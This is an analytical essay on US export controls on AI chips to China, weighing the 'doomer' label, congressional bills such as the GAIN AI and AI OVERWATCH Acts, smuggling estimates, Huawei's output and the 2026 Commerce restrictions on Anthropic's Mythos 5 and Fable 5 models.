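In six months BIS approved more than seventeen times as many H100-class chips for Chinese companies as the Diffusion Rule would have let a country like Poland license in three years without security assurances. Deliveries were low because Beijing held the chips back after BIS had approved them, not because of American restraint. If Beijing had let the chips in in the spring, Nvidia and AMD could have shipped hundreds of thousands that the Biden administration had refused to let them sell.

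But the administration kept the licensing system and has refused many chip sales. Nvidia asked to sell Blackwell chips to China but never got permission, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. BIS approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies requested. It also turned down ByteDance and Alibaba when they sought over 1.1 million chips for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, HeadTopics reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the H200 remained the most advanced chip allowed for China and that he did not expect the policy to change, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*.

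The November 2026 rule tightened controls on rented overseas data centres, which had been supplying much of Chinese companies' computing power. The Institute for Progress had estimated that these data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7 per cent, Hindustan Times reported in *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. If those estimates are right, strictly enforcing the rental rule could matter more than a decision about the H200.

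The administration was also divided. Bessent had complained on television of "leakage" of American chips to China and blamed the Commerce Department, which he said "has the pen", for moving slowly against suspected front companies such as Megaspeed, a Singapore firm. Jensen Huang had resigned from Nvidia on 12 November during a board investigation into his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. He returned on 23 November after Trump intervened. AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026) described the business environment he returned to as more restrictive. Commerce moved to blacklist Megaspeed the same day he returned, according to The Straits Times' *China warns Nvidia’s Jensen Huang comeback doesn’t end ‘malicious’ risks from US*.

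Trump eased the H200 policy after a summit with Xi Jinping, and Beijing treats chip rules as part of the bargain between the two presidents. Its Commerce Ministry said that the November restrictions broke the presidents' understandings and threatened countermeasures, but days later it extended its pause on restricting exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. A licensing system that officials can adjust case by case suits this kind of negotiation much better than a published three-year schedule of caps, but it makes the limits harder for anyone outside the government to predict. Exporters could read the Diffusion Rule's ceilings for 2027 in January 2025, whereas G42 does not know whether it will be able to buy chips freely next May.

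Sacks wanted to keep the leading American chips out of China, and the administration has not licensed them for sale there. The H200, which it has licensed, is two generations behind Rubin. But smugglers still bring in banned chips, and by the end of October 2026 sellers in mainland China were offering servers with Blackwell chips for more than 20 million yuan each.

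## Does the label fit the controls' supporters in Congress and the White House?

The argument over selling chips to China was largely among Republicans. For much of 2025 and 2026, Nvidia and White House officials were at odds with Republican senators and committee chairmen who wanted tighter limits than the administration did. These lawmakers are a good test of the "doomer" label because they publicly proposed their own controls after the Biden officials had left.

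### American buyers first

Senator Jim Banks proposed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act in 2025 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress reliably passes that bill, so it attracts measures that might fail alone. According to Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much*, the text made it US policy to deny export licences for chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, the threshold of the October 2022 controls, and to restrict exports of advanced AI chips while American buyers were waiting for the same ones.

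As written, the bill was harsher on allies than the Diffusion Rule, which would have let companies from 18 partner countries buy without limit. The argument for it was about supply. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, said that every advanced chip sold abroad was one the United States could not use for its own research and growth. The "doomer" label would fit his group better than most of the bill's backers, yet he argued that the bill would speed up American AI.

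Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, and that the bill addressed "a problem that does not exist". If that was true, the waiting-list provision would have cost the company little, since it applied only when Americans were short of chips. But Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, said in *Emergency Pod*, a ChinaTalk interview (Schneider, 2026), that American demand far exceeded supply, so giving Americans priority would in effect have banned sales to China. Nvidia had a better case against the flat denial of licences for the most powerful chips, which would have applied even if Americans had enough chips.

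The company mostly relied on the doomer label instead. The New York Times (2025) reported that the company's lobbying drew Washington insiders into a Silicon Valley quarrel between doomers and "accelerationists", who want to develop AI faster for its economic value. Banks made his defence on *War Room*, the podcast of Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. He said that nothing was more "America First" than "making sure that our chips don't go to our enemies", and that he did not see how anybody could oppose his bill.

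In November 2025 White House officials urged members of Congress to reject the measure, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). The bill described in that article was narrower than before, giving Americans priority over buyers in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, so Nvidia's comparison with a worldwide licensing rule no longer fit well. On 3 December Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that lawmakers had left the measure out of the defence bill. Trump cleared exports of the H200 to China the same month.

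Bloomberg also wrote that the "America first" framing was designed to appeal to the administration, so Banks's slogan is imperfect evidence of his motives. But he carried on after the framing had failed to win over the White House, working alongside Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat. He was still angry a year later, at the Senate Banking Committee hearing of 3 December 2026. When Jensen Huang said that the highest-end chips should go to American companies, Banks answered that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight a bill that would have required this. Huang said he did not know the bill's details.

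### Reviewing chips like arms sales

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025. It would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries. Mast modelled it on the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, under which Congress gets notice of large arms sales and can vote against them.

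All of the bill's cosponsors the following month were Republicans, and several chaired committees. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, endorsed the bill. So did American Compass, a conservative think tank whose chief economist, Oren Cass, called it "how America First policy looks". Microsoft also endorsed it after lobbying against the Diffusion Rule, so the company evidently saw the two as different policies.

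On 15 January 2026, the day BIS published the H200 rule, about a dozen conservative influencers began attacking the bill on X. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, compared their posts in Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*. Eight of the accounts wrote about winning or losing the "AI race", and seven made some version of the claim that the bill would "strip" Trump of his authority. Two used the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners". Two also wrote "AI" with a lower-case L in place of the capital I, an error that two people are unlikely to make independently.

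The typing error is good evidence that at least some of the influencers worked from a shared text, but it doesn't show that anyone paid them. Several of the accounts had earlier promoted films or causes linked to Influenceable, a firm that pays conservative influencers for posts. The Midas Project acknowledged that it had no proof of payment for these posts and that people in the same political circle might have shared talking points. Neither Nvidia nor Influenceable answered its request for comment.

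Some of the posts were wrong about the bill. One account said a long list of "degenerate Democrats" had sponsored it. The activist Laura Loomer, who has 1.8 million followers, called it "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight" and warned that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, could use it to approve chip sales to China, but the bill gave Congress a power to block sales. The complaint that it weakened the president was fairer, since Trump would have had to share a decision he could otherwise make alone.

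None of the posts that the Midas Project quoted called the bill's supporters doomers or effective altruists. Loomer came closest when she listed Anthropic's Dario Amodei among them, next to "Never-Trumpers" and former Biden staff. In September 2025 Nvidia presented a Republican senator's bill as the work of people afraid of AI, and four months later influencers presented a Republican chairman's bill as the work of Democrats. Both Nvidia and the influencers portrayed the sponsors as dupes, which let them avoid addressing the sponsors' reasons.

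David Sacks, then still the White House AI adviser, reposted one of the attacks with the word "Correct". The post blamed Never Trumpers and former Obama and Biden staff, much as Sacks had blamed former Biden officials on All-In. He may have been agreeing only with the post's argument about presidential authority. Mast told Axios, "My job is not to be a yes-man to David Sacks" or to Huang, and said the industry did not want anything to stop it from selling chips to China. An unnamed ally of the White House called Mast "Huawei's Employee of the Month". Nvidia's spokesperson said the administration's critics were "unintentionally promoting the interests of foreign competitors".

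### The defence bill of 2026

Mast's side gained ground over the following year. By June 2026 his committee had approved eighteen export control bills in a couple of months, which McGuire says is more than ever before. The Senate added its own version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, by Banks and Warren, to its defence bill. The scandal over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed broke in November. Huang accepted in closed-door testimony on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, quoted in The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Huang maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

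Republican leaders who had mostly kept quiet about the H200 now supported new limits. Senate Majority Leader John Thune called them highly probable. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Speaker Mike Johnson and Jeffries both backed adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve including three measures. Both chambers still had to pass the final bill, she reported the next day.

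The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, though Lau and colleagues, writing three days before Eastland, described the ban as permanent. It would also restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track where exported chips are or monitor stocks of them. The MATCH Act would have officials negotiate with allies over sales of chipmaking machines to China, and then impose American controls on foreign suppliers.

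As Eastland describes it, the ban would not cover the H200. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, so the bill would mostly turn his current limit into law and stop him from bargaining it away. His support for that limit is hard to reconcile with the theory that only doomers want to restrict the most powerful chips.

Opponents can argue against the controls without using the "doomer" label. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former Republican congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then built satellites with no American parts and sold them as free of American restrictions. He expects the same to happen with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

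This is a serious argument, though the Huawei figures support it less well than the satellites do. In those months Beijing was holding back H200s that Washington had approved, so Huawei's recent growth is partly due to Chinese import policy as well as American controls. The author could reply that the earlier controls had given Beijing its reason to switch.

### The reasons supporters gave

Most of the Republicans talked about China. Representative Michael McCaul of Texas, Mast's predecessor as chairman, said at a hearing in January 2026 that the Chinese "steal so much intellectual property" and that America did not have to sell to them as well. In November he gave a military reason, telling Fox News, "We are arming China by selling these chips," according to RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri said that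 beating China meant limiting its ability to use American technology. Warren emphasized smuggling. She wanted exported chips tagged to show which country they reached, and accused Huang of lying about what he knew of diversion.

The main argument for the GAIN AI Act was chip supply for American companies, but lawmakers made that argument less often afterwards. Human rights hardly came up. BIS had cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens as a reason for the controls in 2022, but none of these lawmakers did so in these remarks.

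Some Republicans do worry about AI itself. *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an alliance on the right between populists worried about jobs, family groups worried about what chatbots do to children, and national security conservatives worried about China. Bannon is one of the populists, but on China he sounds like the national security conservatives. He told Mitchell that AI was keeping people in their twenties out of the professions, and he mocked the "Broligarchs" for saying that China could safely have the whole American AI system. He criticizes AI because he fears unemployment, but that isn't why he wants to keep chips from China.

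McGuire came closest to an AI safety argument. He told Schneider that governments need time to work out how to regulate powerful AI, and that a large lead over China would give them that time. Without it, he said, officials would regulate hastily and badly. He worried about hacking and, even more, about biological threats, against which defences are slow to deploy. But he opposed halting development, because he thought other countries would reach the same level anyway.

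Lawmakers who campaigned for chip controls mostly talked about something other than AI risk. Their public reasons may not show their private views, because politicians choose reasons that will persuade, and a Republican who feared runaway AI would have done better to talk about China. But members of both parties do discuss AI risk openly. More than two dozen House members joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November 2026, and one of its three leaders is Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Its announced work is writing AI bills and responding to incidents, not restricting exports.

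### The administration's own turn

In February 2025 Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. That June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave a few dozen companies access to Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that officials considered it a national security risk. They began discussing a formal review of new models before release, and in May Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to theirs.

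Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* applied the "doomer" label to the officials who had used it. Its author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The headline uses the word loosely, since the officials were alarmed by hacking, not the end of humanity, but Sacks and Nvidia had used it just as loosely.

The two White House officials most associated with the attack on AI safety groups were leaving around this time. Sacks had given up his post as adviser in March, and Sriram Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that influence passed to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, while Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council carried on the old approach. Sacks could still intervene from outside. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*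 (2026) reported that Trump was due to sign an order on AI security on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. On 2 June Trump signed a weaker, voluntary order, which invited developers to show the government their models up to 30 days before release. It repeated that the United States refused to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

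Ten days later Lutnick sent Anthropic a private letter requiring a licence before any foreigner anywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models. Fable 5 had been public for three days. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that a US company had told officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards and use their full hacking abilities. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody.

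On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with the government, DW reported.

### One control dropped, another adopted

The Diffusion Rule had contained a control on exporting model weights, which the same Commerce Department had chosen not to enforce. The two controls differ in ways that matter for the charge of overreach:

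| | Diffusion Rule's control on weights | Lutnick's letter of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, with exceptions | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| Needed a licence | Sending the weights abroad | Any foreigner's access, including online |
| Foreigners exempt | Companies from partner countries that met security conditions | Nobody until 26 June |
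| How companies learned of it | A published rule with its reasons | A private letter |
| In practice | Unenforced | In force for 18 days |

Lutnick's letter covered fewer models than the Diffusion Rule but was much more severe for their users, because it also restricted use over the internet, which the rule did not restrict. McGuire observed that Canadians had lost access to the models while loopholes left the chips that make such models "free to be sent to China".

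So officials dropped one control as excessive and then adopted a related one with fewer safeguards. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, reported that Lutnick had not explained why the restrictions were necessary. He cited two legal powers, one over emerging technologies essential to national security and one over items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using the second against all foreigners worldwide.

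Jeffrey Kessler, who had told BIS not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, defended the letter before Mast's committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not needed to approve it. He also said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

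The officials can defend themselves against the charge of inconsistency, because a control on weights would not have stopped foreigners from misusing a model through Anthropic's own website, which was the danger reported in June. They could also say that the evidence had changed, because no model available in January 2025 could do what Mythos did. But BIS had already cited easier cyber attacks as a reason for controlling weights. By acting on that danger seventeen months later, Commerce in effect conceded that at least this part of the rule's reasoning was not science fiction.

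Hostility to Anthropic may also explain the letter. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*” noted speculation that the government was singling it out. But OpenAI's next model also went through government review, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that OpenAI called the arrangement unsustainable. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary process, which makes the process much less voluntary.

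In March, Sacks warned that Anthropic wanted companies to need Washington's permission before releasing a model. Within three months, Trump's Commerce Department had made Anthropic ask permission, citing hacking and foreign intelligence, and the company objected that the process was neither transparent nor fair. The administration had still not published its framework for reviewing models in October, when Conner (2026) called it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

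## Do the controls depend on believing that superintelligence is near?

Most of the lawmakers who campaigned for chip controls talked about China, but Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argued that the controls still rest on an assumption about how soon superintelligence will arrive. It appeared on 26 February, two months after President Trump cleared the H200 for sale to China, and did not call anyone a doomer.

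If superintelligence is a few years away and only the best American chips can get a country there, delaying China by even a few years would give the United States a permanent economic, technological and military advantage that far outweighs Nvidia's lost sales. But Brookings thought that scaling, which means improving models by training bigger ones on more data and more chips, had "hit a wall". In its view, rival models were becoming hard to tell apart, and future gains would come from useful products such as Anthropic's coding tool. A blockade would then mainly shut American companies out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and leave it to improving Chinese chips. The Chinese company Zhipu had already built GLM-5, a model with similar coding ability, entirely on domestic chips. Brookings concluded only that the toughest possible controls were no longer justified and that licensing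 the H200 with conditions was the right direction.

The claim about AI hitting a wall has not held up well. In April, Anthropic said that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and browser. Mythos is not a superintelligence, and a company's claims about its own product deserve some suspicion, but Trump's officials believed enough of them to restrict a later version. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, that many people who run the leading AI companies also expect scaling to continue, which could bring superintelligence within three to five years.

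Brookings also treated the belief that chips drive AI progress as the same as the belief that superintelligence is near. It quoted Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War* and attributed the 2022 controls to the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips "would drive progress in artificial intelligence". Someone can believe that and still expect progress to be gradual. By Brookings' chronology, the conversation turned to superintelligence after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some weeks after BIS had issued the first rule.

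### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Brookings took its question from *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2026 Foreign Affairs article by Jake Sullivan, who had backed the controls as Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who had built AI systems for the government. Sullivan and Feldman asked whether AI would accelerate towards superintelligence or plateau for a long time at "bounded and jagged" intelligence, which is impressive at some tasks and poor at others. They also asked whether rivals could easily copy a breakthrough, and whether China was really racing to the frontier or waiting to imitate. Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds, and Sullivan and Feldman did not say which was most likely.

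In the four worlds where China is racing, they gave this advice about chip controls:

| | Breakthroughs are hard to copy | Breakthroughs are easy to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is achievable | Tighten as far as officials can enforce | Useless if China has good chips of its own; otherwise a way to buy time |
| AI stays bounded and jagged | Still valuable for slowing China, if they don't hinder the spread of American systems | Less benefit, and in extreme cases harmful |

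Brookings described the case where superintelligence is near and chip controls are worth having, but left out the case where superintelligence never comes and the controls are still worth having. The advice depends as much on whether China can copy American advances as on whether superintelligence is near. On this view, a person who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can support the controls, and a person who expects it next year can think them pointless because China will copy whatever American companies invent.

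Sullivan is not neutral, since he helped introduce the controls, which are useful in most of these cases under his framework. But the framework doesn't depend on his good faith, and critics of the controls can use it too, by arguing that copying is easy. Brookings partly did this when it pointed to GLM-5.

### Two forecasts, two policies

Officials have to choose a policy before they know which forecast is right. The table lists what supporters and opponents of the controls say the United States would gain and lose under each forecast.

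| | AI progress accelerates | AI progress plateaus |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict chips to China | Gain: American developers reach dangerous abilities first, and software makers get time to fix flaws. Loss: Nvidia's sales, and its hold on what Chinese developers build with. | Gain: China's army, hackers and police have less computing power for uses that already exist. Loss: the same sales, in return for a smaller advantage, while Huawei picks up the customers. |
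| Sell chips to China | Gain: revenue, and Chinese developers who stay on Nvidia's software. Loss: China reaches the same abilities sooner and can run more copies of each model. | Gain: revenue, and a better chance that other countries' AI runs on American chips. Loss: more computing power for the Chinese military, and fewer chips for American buyers while supply is short. |

Military use is a reason not to sell advanced chips to China whether or not superintelligence is near. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* pointed out that the United States had already used AI for targeting and logistics in its air campaign over Iran. It argued that armies, like companies, keep finding uses for more computing power. Jensen Huang told students at Stanford that the Chinese military would avoid American AI technology, just as the Pentagon avoids Chinese systems. But Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang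 slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* noted that some Chinese universities with deep ties to the defence industry had acquired servers with Nvidia's A100 chips. ChinaTalk also cited CSET researchers Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul on Chinese military purchase orders for Nvidia hardware.

The military argument for the controls is weakest for projects that need few chips. Dean Ball, the former Trump official, said the Chinese army would get whatever chips it needed. He is probably right about a project that needs a few thousand, because smugglers have brought far more than that into China. Controls can do more against uses that need very large numbers of chips.

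The cyber argument also holds whether or not superintelligence is near, since models that find software flaws already exist. It is much stronger if progress accelerates, because each few months of lead then matters more. ChinaTalk supports the controls but doubted that cyber attacks would be decisive. Defenders can cut important networks off from the internet, and an advantage in software tends not to last.

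Surveillance is a reason for the controls that does not depend on any forecast about AI. BIS cited it in 2022, when the Chinese state was already using AI to watch people. But it is an awkward reason for restricting the best chips, because recognising faces probably takes much less computing power than training a frontier model. Weaker chips that BIS allows, or Chinese ones, could therefore handle much of the surveillance.

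The main argument for selling chips to China is market share, and it gets stronger if AI progress plateaus. If everybody's models are about equally good, customers will choose on price and convenience, and the companies with the widest reach will do best. But in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who owns Nvidia shares, argued that a ban costs Nvidia little revenue in 2026. Chips are scarce, and each one sold to China is one fewer for American companies, as the GAIN AI Act's supporters had argued. Mowshowitz expects superintelligence, but he said this point holds even if AI remains an ordinary technology. Huang says American companies are short of electricity more than chips. If he is right, some of the chips they couldn't plug in could go to China without reducing the number they can use.

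The last argument is that Chinese developers' dependence on American software gives Washington influence. If that dependence is real, this argument would also hold whether or not superintelligence is near.

The forecast that superintelligence is near mostly affects how much weight each argument deserves. Only the most extreme policy, tightening every control to the limit regardless of the consequences, depends on it. The forecast matters more for the Diffusion Rule than for the China controls. Sullivan and Feldman warned that, without superintelligence, Washington should be careful not to obstruct the spread of American systems abroad. Capping chip exports to Poland or India would have obstructed it, so Brookings and David Sacks have a better case on this rule.

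Sullivan and Feldman also advised officials to ask which policies they could reverse if their forecast proved wrong. This advice seems to favour restriction, since a government can lift a ban but cannot recall chips already exported. But chips lose their relative value quickly. According to *AI chips*, a page by the research institute Epoch AI, the computing power of new AI chips sold worldwide doubles about every nine months. H200s sold in 2026 will therefore soon be a small part of the total. Huang would add that lost customers are hard to win back.

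### Bombs and uranium

Huang gave the fullest version of his case on 15 April 2026, when he argued for more than half an hour with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel said he was unsure whether the United States should sell the chips and was taking the side opposite Huang's.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic had compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Huang called the comparison "lunacy" on the podcast and "stupid" at Stanford. He told the students that a billion people had Nvidia GPUs and that he recommended them to his own family, but that he didn't recommend atomic bombs to anybody. He was right that the comparison is poor, since a bomb has one use and most uses of a GPU are harmless.

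Patel offered a better analogy, enriched uranium, which can run a power station or go into a weapon. Huang called this "lousy" too, because, he said, China can make its own chips. Even if the analogy held, it would not support a ban, because countries sell each other low-enriched uranium for power stations under international inspection. That looks more like the H200 policy, in which BIS licenses sales subject to checks on the buyer, than like an embargo. The checks differ, though, because inspectors can weigh uranium but none monitors what a chip in Shenzhen is computing.

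When Patel pressed him on cyber attacks, Huang said that American and Chinese researchers should talk and agree on what not to use AI for. ChinaTalk called this "willfully naïve" and recalled that the truce on hacking Barack Obama sought with Xi Jinping lasted perhaps three months. The US can hold talks and keep the controls, so the need for talks is not an argument for selling China the chips.

### Does China already have enough?

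Huang's main reply to Patel was that the controls could not keep China from having a model like Mythos. He said Anthropic had trained it on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power, of a kind that was abundant in China. China, he said, makes about 60 per cent of the world's mainstream chips and has half the world's AI researchers, cheap electricity, and empty data centres that already have power. Its best AI chips come from the 7-nanometre generation, behind Nvidia's, but he argued that Chinese companies could link four or ten times as many together. He called the 7-nanometre chips "essentially Hopper" and said that developers had trained most of today's models on the Hopper generation.

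Patel answered that no particular amount is enough. More chips let a developer train a better model, reach a given capability sooner and run more copies, and a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. American companies had used their lead with Mythos to let others fix their software before anyone else had a similar model.

The economics writer Noah Smith found a contradiction in Huang's position. In *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, Smith (2026) asked why AI companies would pay the prices that bring Nvidia up to $120 billion a year in profit if many cheap old chips worked as well. Huang had told Patel that Chinese researchers were "limited in compute" and invented clever algorithms to make up for it. The empty data centres don't support Huang's argument either because, as Mowshowitz noted, extra chips would be most useful in a country with spare electricity and too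 few chips.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026, from customs records and Chinese production, that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, a sevenfold American lead. Huang had told Patel that the United States had a hundred times more than anywhere else, which would have made a few sales to China look trivial.

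Epoch AI's earlier *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which counted by owner instead of location, estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. That figure excluded smuggled chips, which Epoch later put at about 3 per cent of the world's stock.

The share would fall if the controls worked, but it would also fall if American companies simply spent much more, as they have. The shares alone are not enough to tell these causes apart. Another article in Foreign Affairs, which gives similar shares, notes that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend trillions of dollars on chips, data centres and power.

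Huang is right about the threshold, though. Epoch's figures imply that China had the equivalent of nearly 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. That is enough for almost forty clusters of 50,000 chips, each of which could have trained a model past the Diffusion Rule's threshold. No chip control could have stopped China from training one model of that size. The controls can affect how many large models China trains, how big they are and how many people can use them, so additional chips still matter. If Beijing had let in all the roughly 879,000 chips that BIS approved by May 2026, nearly all of them presumably H200s or similar, China's total would have risen by more than two-fifths. The approvals came close to the volume cap, which CNAS had estimated would permit 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, according to *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective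 Altruism Forum.

Linking large numbers of older chips is also harder than Huang suggested, or at least Chinese companies hadn't done it on the American scale. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's Ascend chips, had 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest in the world. This suggests that plentiful electricity had not yet made up for scarce chips, though one site doesn't prove that China couldn't build a bigger one.

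### How many chips get through anyway?

Epoch AI's central estimate in *Diversion and resale* (2026) is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggling would have been a secondary source at the low end of that range, but at the high end it would have supplied more than legal imports and Chinese factories combined.

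The range is wide because undetected smuggling has no public record. Epoch estimated the total in two ways. It first added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled them up to account for undetected cases. This gave a middle estimate of about 530,000. It also estimated how many dealers in China sold banned chips and how many each one sold, which gave a middle estimate of about 700,000.

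Both depend on strong assumptions. Nearly nine-tenths of the chips on Epoch's list of diversion cases come from two sets of allegations, one about employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other about the Singapore company Megaspeed, and no court had ruled on most of what Epoch listed. To estimate total smuggling from these cases, Epoch assumed that between 10 and 80 per cent of it comes to light, with a middle value of 25 per cent based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the true figure were 60 per cent, the diversion estimate would fall by more than half.

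Other estimates are similar, but the agreement is weaker support than it appears because they are partly based on the same work. ChinaTalk's analyst Aqib Zakaria put the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents, starting from CNAS's estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 (range 20,000 to 800,000). Epoch also based its model of the dealers on the CNAS work. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese marketplaces, found 132 listings for banned chips and described the data as patchy and probably unreliable.

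Customs records offer a more independent check. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In September 2026 Epoch AI said the gap was consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though customs offices can also record the same shipment differently for innocent reasons.

Smuggling on this scale is a serious failure of the controls, but they may still limit China's supply, because Chinese companies might have bought even more chips if sales had been legal. These estimates also don't cover the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

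### Do bans build up Huawei?

Huang also argued that the controls created the competitor they were meant to prevent. In remarks reported by Fortune (2025), he said Nvidia had gone from 95 per cent of the Chinese market to nothing, and that he couldn't imagine any policymaker thinking that was a good idea. He told Patel that Huawei had just had a record year and that the controls had accelerated China's chip industry. He feared that developers would design the best open Chinese models for Huawei's chips, and that companies in India, Africa or the Middle East that adopted those models would buy Huawei's hardware because it ran them best.

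"Nothing" was a slight exaggeration, since Nvidia still sold China some chips, and Beijing caused part of the loss. But the mechanism is real, and it is why CSET's researchers had wanted to restrict chipmaking machines before chips.

On present evidence, those machines matter most. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year, and that this could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei could not get foreign memory chips. Huawei can set sales records while falling further behind Nvidia, because Nvidia is growing faster.

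Huang told Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips. The reported figure for China in the first half of 2026 was 572,000. Patel estimated that Huawei's 910C was a third to a half as powerful as an H200. If all 572,000 chips were about that good, they matched roughly 190,000 to 290,000 H200s. BIS approved at least three times that number for Chinese companies over about the same period.

This weakens Huang's claim that selling to China would hold Huawei back, at least for now. Mowshowitz passed on an estimate that Huawei could meet only 1 to 4 per cent of Chinese demand. A company in that position can sell everything it makes whether or not Nvidia is in the market, and shortages of chipmaking equipment and memory limit how much it can make. Smith even said that the controls on chipmaking equipment were the only reason anyone was still debating the controls on chips.

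Epoch's projection depends on those controls lasting. ChinaTalk complained in April that the Trump administration had done almost nothing to close gaps in them. If Chinese factories got the machines or the memory, the forecast of 1 per cent would no longer hold, and the customers and software experience that Huawei had gained under the ban would start to matter. This is the strongest argument for Huang's view, and it applies more to the 2030s than to 2026.

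How much it matters depends on whether developers get stuck with one kind of chip. Patel doubted that they do, noting that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years without stopping Chinese rivals from taking over, and that Anthropic runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. Huang answered that computers are different from cars. Businesses have stayed with the same processor families for decades because moving software is slow and expensive.

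Both have a point, because the answer probably differs by customer. Anthropic can afford engineers to adapt its models to three kinds of chip. A small company in Nairobi is more likely to use whatever works without modification.

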